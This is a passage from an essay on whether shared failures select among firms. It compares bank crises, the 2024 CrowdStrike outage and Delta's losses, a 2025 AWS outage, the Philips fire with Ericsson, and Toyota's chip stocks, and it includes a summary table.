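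The banks that did badly in both crises tended to borrow more, rely more on short-term funding and grow faster beforehand. Their behaviour was stable enough for selection to act on, and like delegation in the earlier examples, it brought growth in calm years. But these banks survived the 1998 shock and were still at risk of failing nine years later. They also seem to have learned very little compared with Ericsson and Toyota.

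### Software failures that end within days

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand. Among US airlines, Southwest was largely unaffected, and American and United recovered sooner than Delta, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

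Delta told investors that the disruption had cost it $380 million in revenue. That was a painful loss for one week, but only about 0.6 per cent of the airline's annual revenue. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent yearly chance of failure, caution was the better strategy only if a failure destroyed more than 31 per cent of a delegating firm's capital. An airline that had spent even 1 per cent of its revenue each year to avoid such a failure would have wasted most of the money.

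The airlines also show that firms with the same supplier can suffer very different losses. Delta took longer to restore its crew-scheduling system, and Microsoft suggested outdated technology was to blame. A tested plan for restoring computers quickly could therefore have prevented most of the damage to Delta, even with the same supplier.

Few customers left CrowdStrike. For the quarter that ended in October 2024, the company reported retaining 97 per cent of its recurring revenue, down less than half a percentage point. It had offered customers extra products and flexible terms, and many were in the middle of a contract, so this doesn't prove that they were satisfied. But most of the firms that had failed together in July still depended on the same supplier in the autumn.

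Cloud outages tend to be even shorter. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of businesses, including the AI search company Perplexity, for about 15 hours. A firm that could sell nothing for 15 hours would lose less than 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, and many customers would come back the next day. Outages of this length can justify a cheap fallback, but they have very little effect on which firms dominate an industry.

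### Lasting changes and temporary gains

| Shared failure | Loss to less protected firms | How long it lasted | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips fire, 2000 | About 14% of the phones Ericsson could have sold that year | Six weeks or more at the plant, and most of a year at Ericsson | Ericsson gave up independent phone making, partly for other reasons |
| Chip shortage, 2021 | 13% of GM's US sales | More than a year | Toyota led for one year, and rivals began to copy it |
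| Banking crises | Failure, for the weakest banks | Several years | Banks with more capital survived more often and gained market share |
| CrowdStrike fault, 2024 | About 0.6% of Delta's yearly revenue | Five days at Delta | Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike |

The banks provide the strongest evidence of selection, because across many firms both survival and market share depended on protection. The Philips fire is weaker evidence, because it was only one of several causes of Ericsson's permanent exit and the sample is two companies. Toyota's rise to the top was mostly temporary, and the spread of its methods through the industry may matter more. Neither the size of the loss from the CrowdStrike fault nor customers' behaviour afterwards suggests much selection.

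Longer-lasting losses generally changed an industry more, because customers had time to find another supplier and weakened firms ran out of money. But a long shortage can also use up a firm's protection, as it did at Toyota. A firm whose fallback holds for six months may win customers during a six-month failure but lose them again if the failure lasts two years.

These cases are weaker evidence about the mathematics of bet-hedging than they seem. Toyota's chip stocks and Nokia's daily checks were probably cheap enough to pay for themselves on average, and small banks benefited from capital even in normal times, so these precautions look more like insurance than bet-hedging. Testing the theory would require a precaution that pays off only because failures are shared. Firms that buy such protection are hard to find, perhaps because they are the least likely to last until the failure comes,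 as the earlier calculations suggest.
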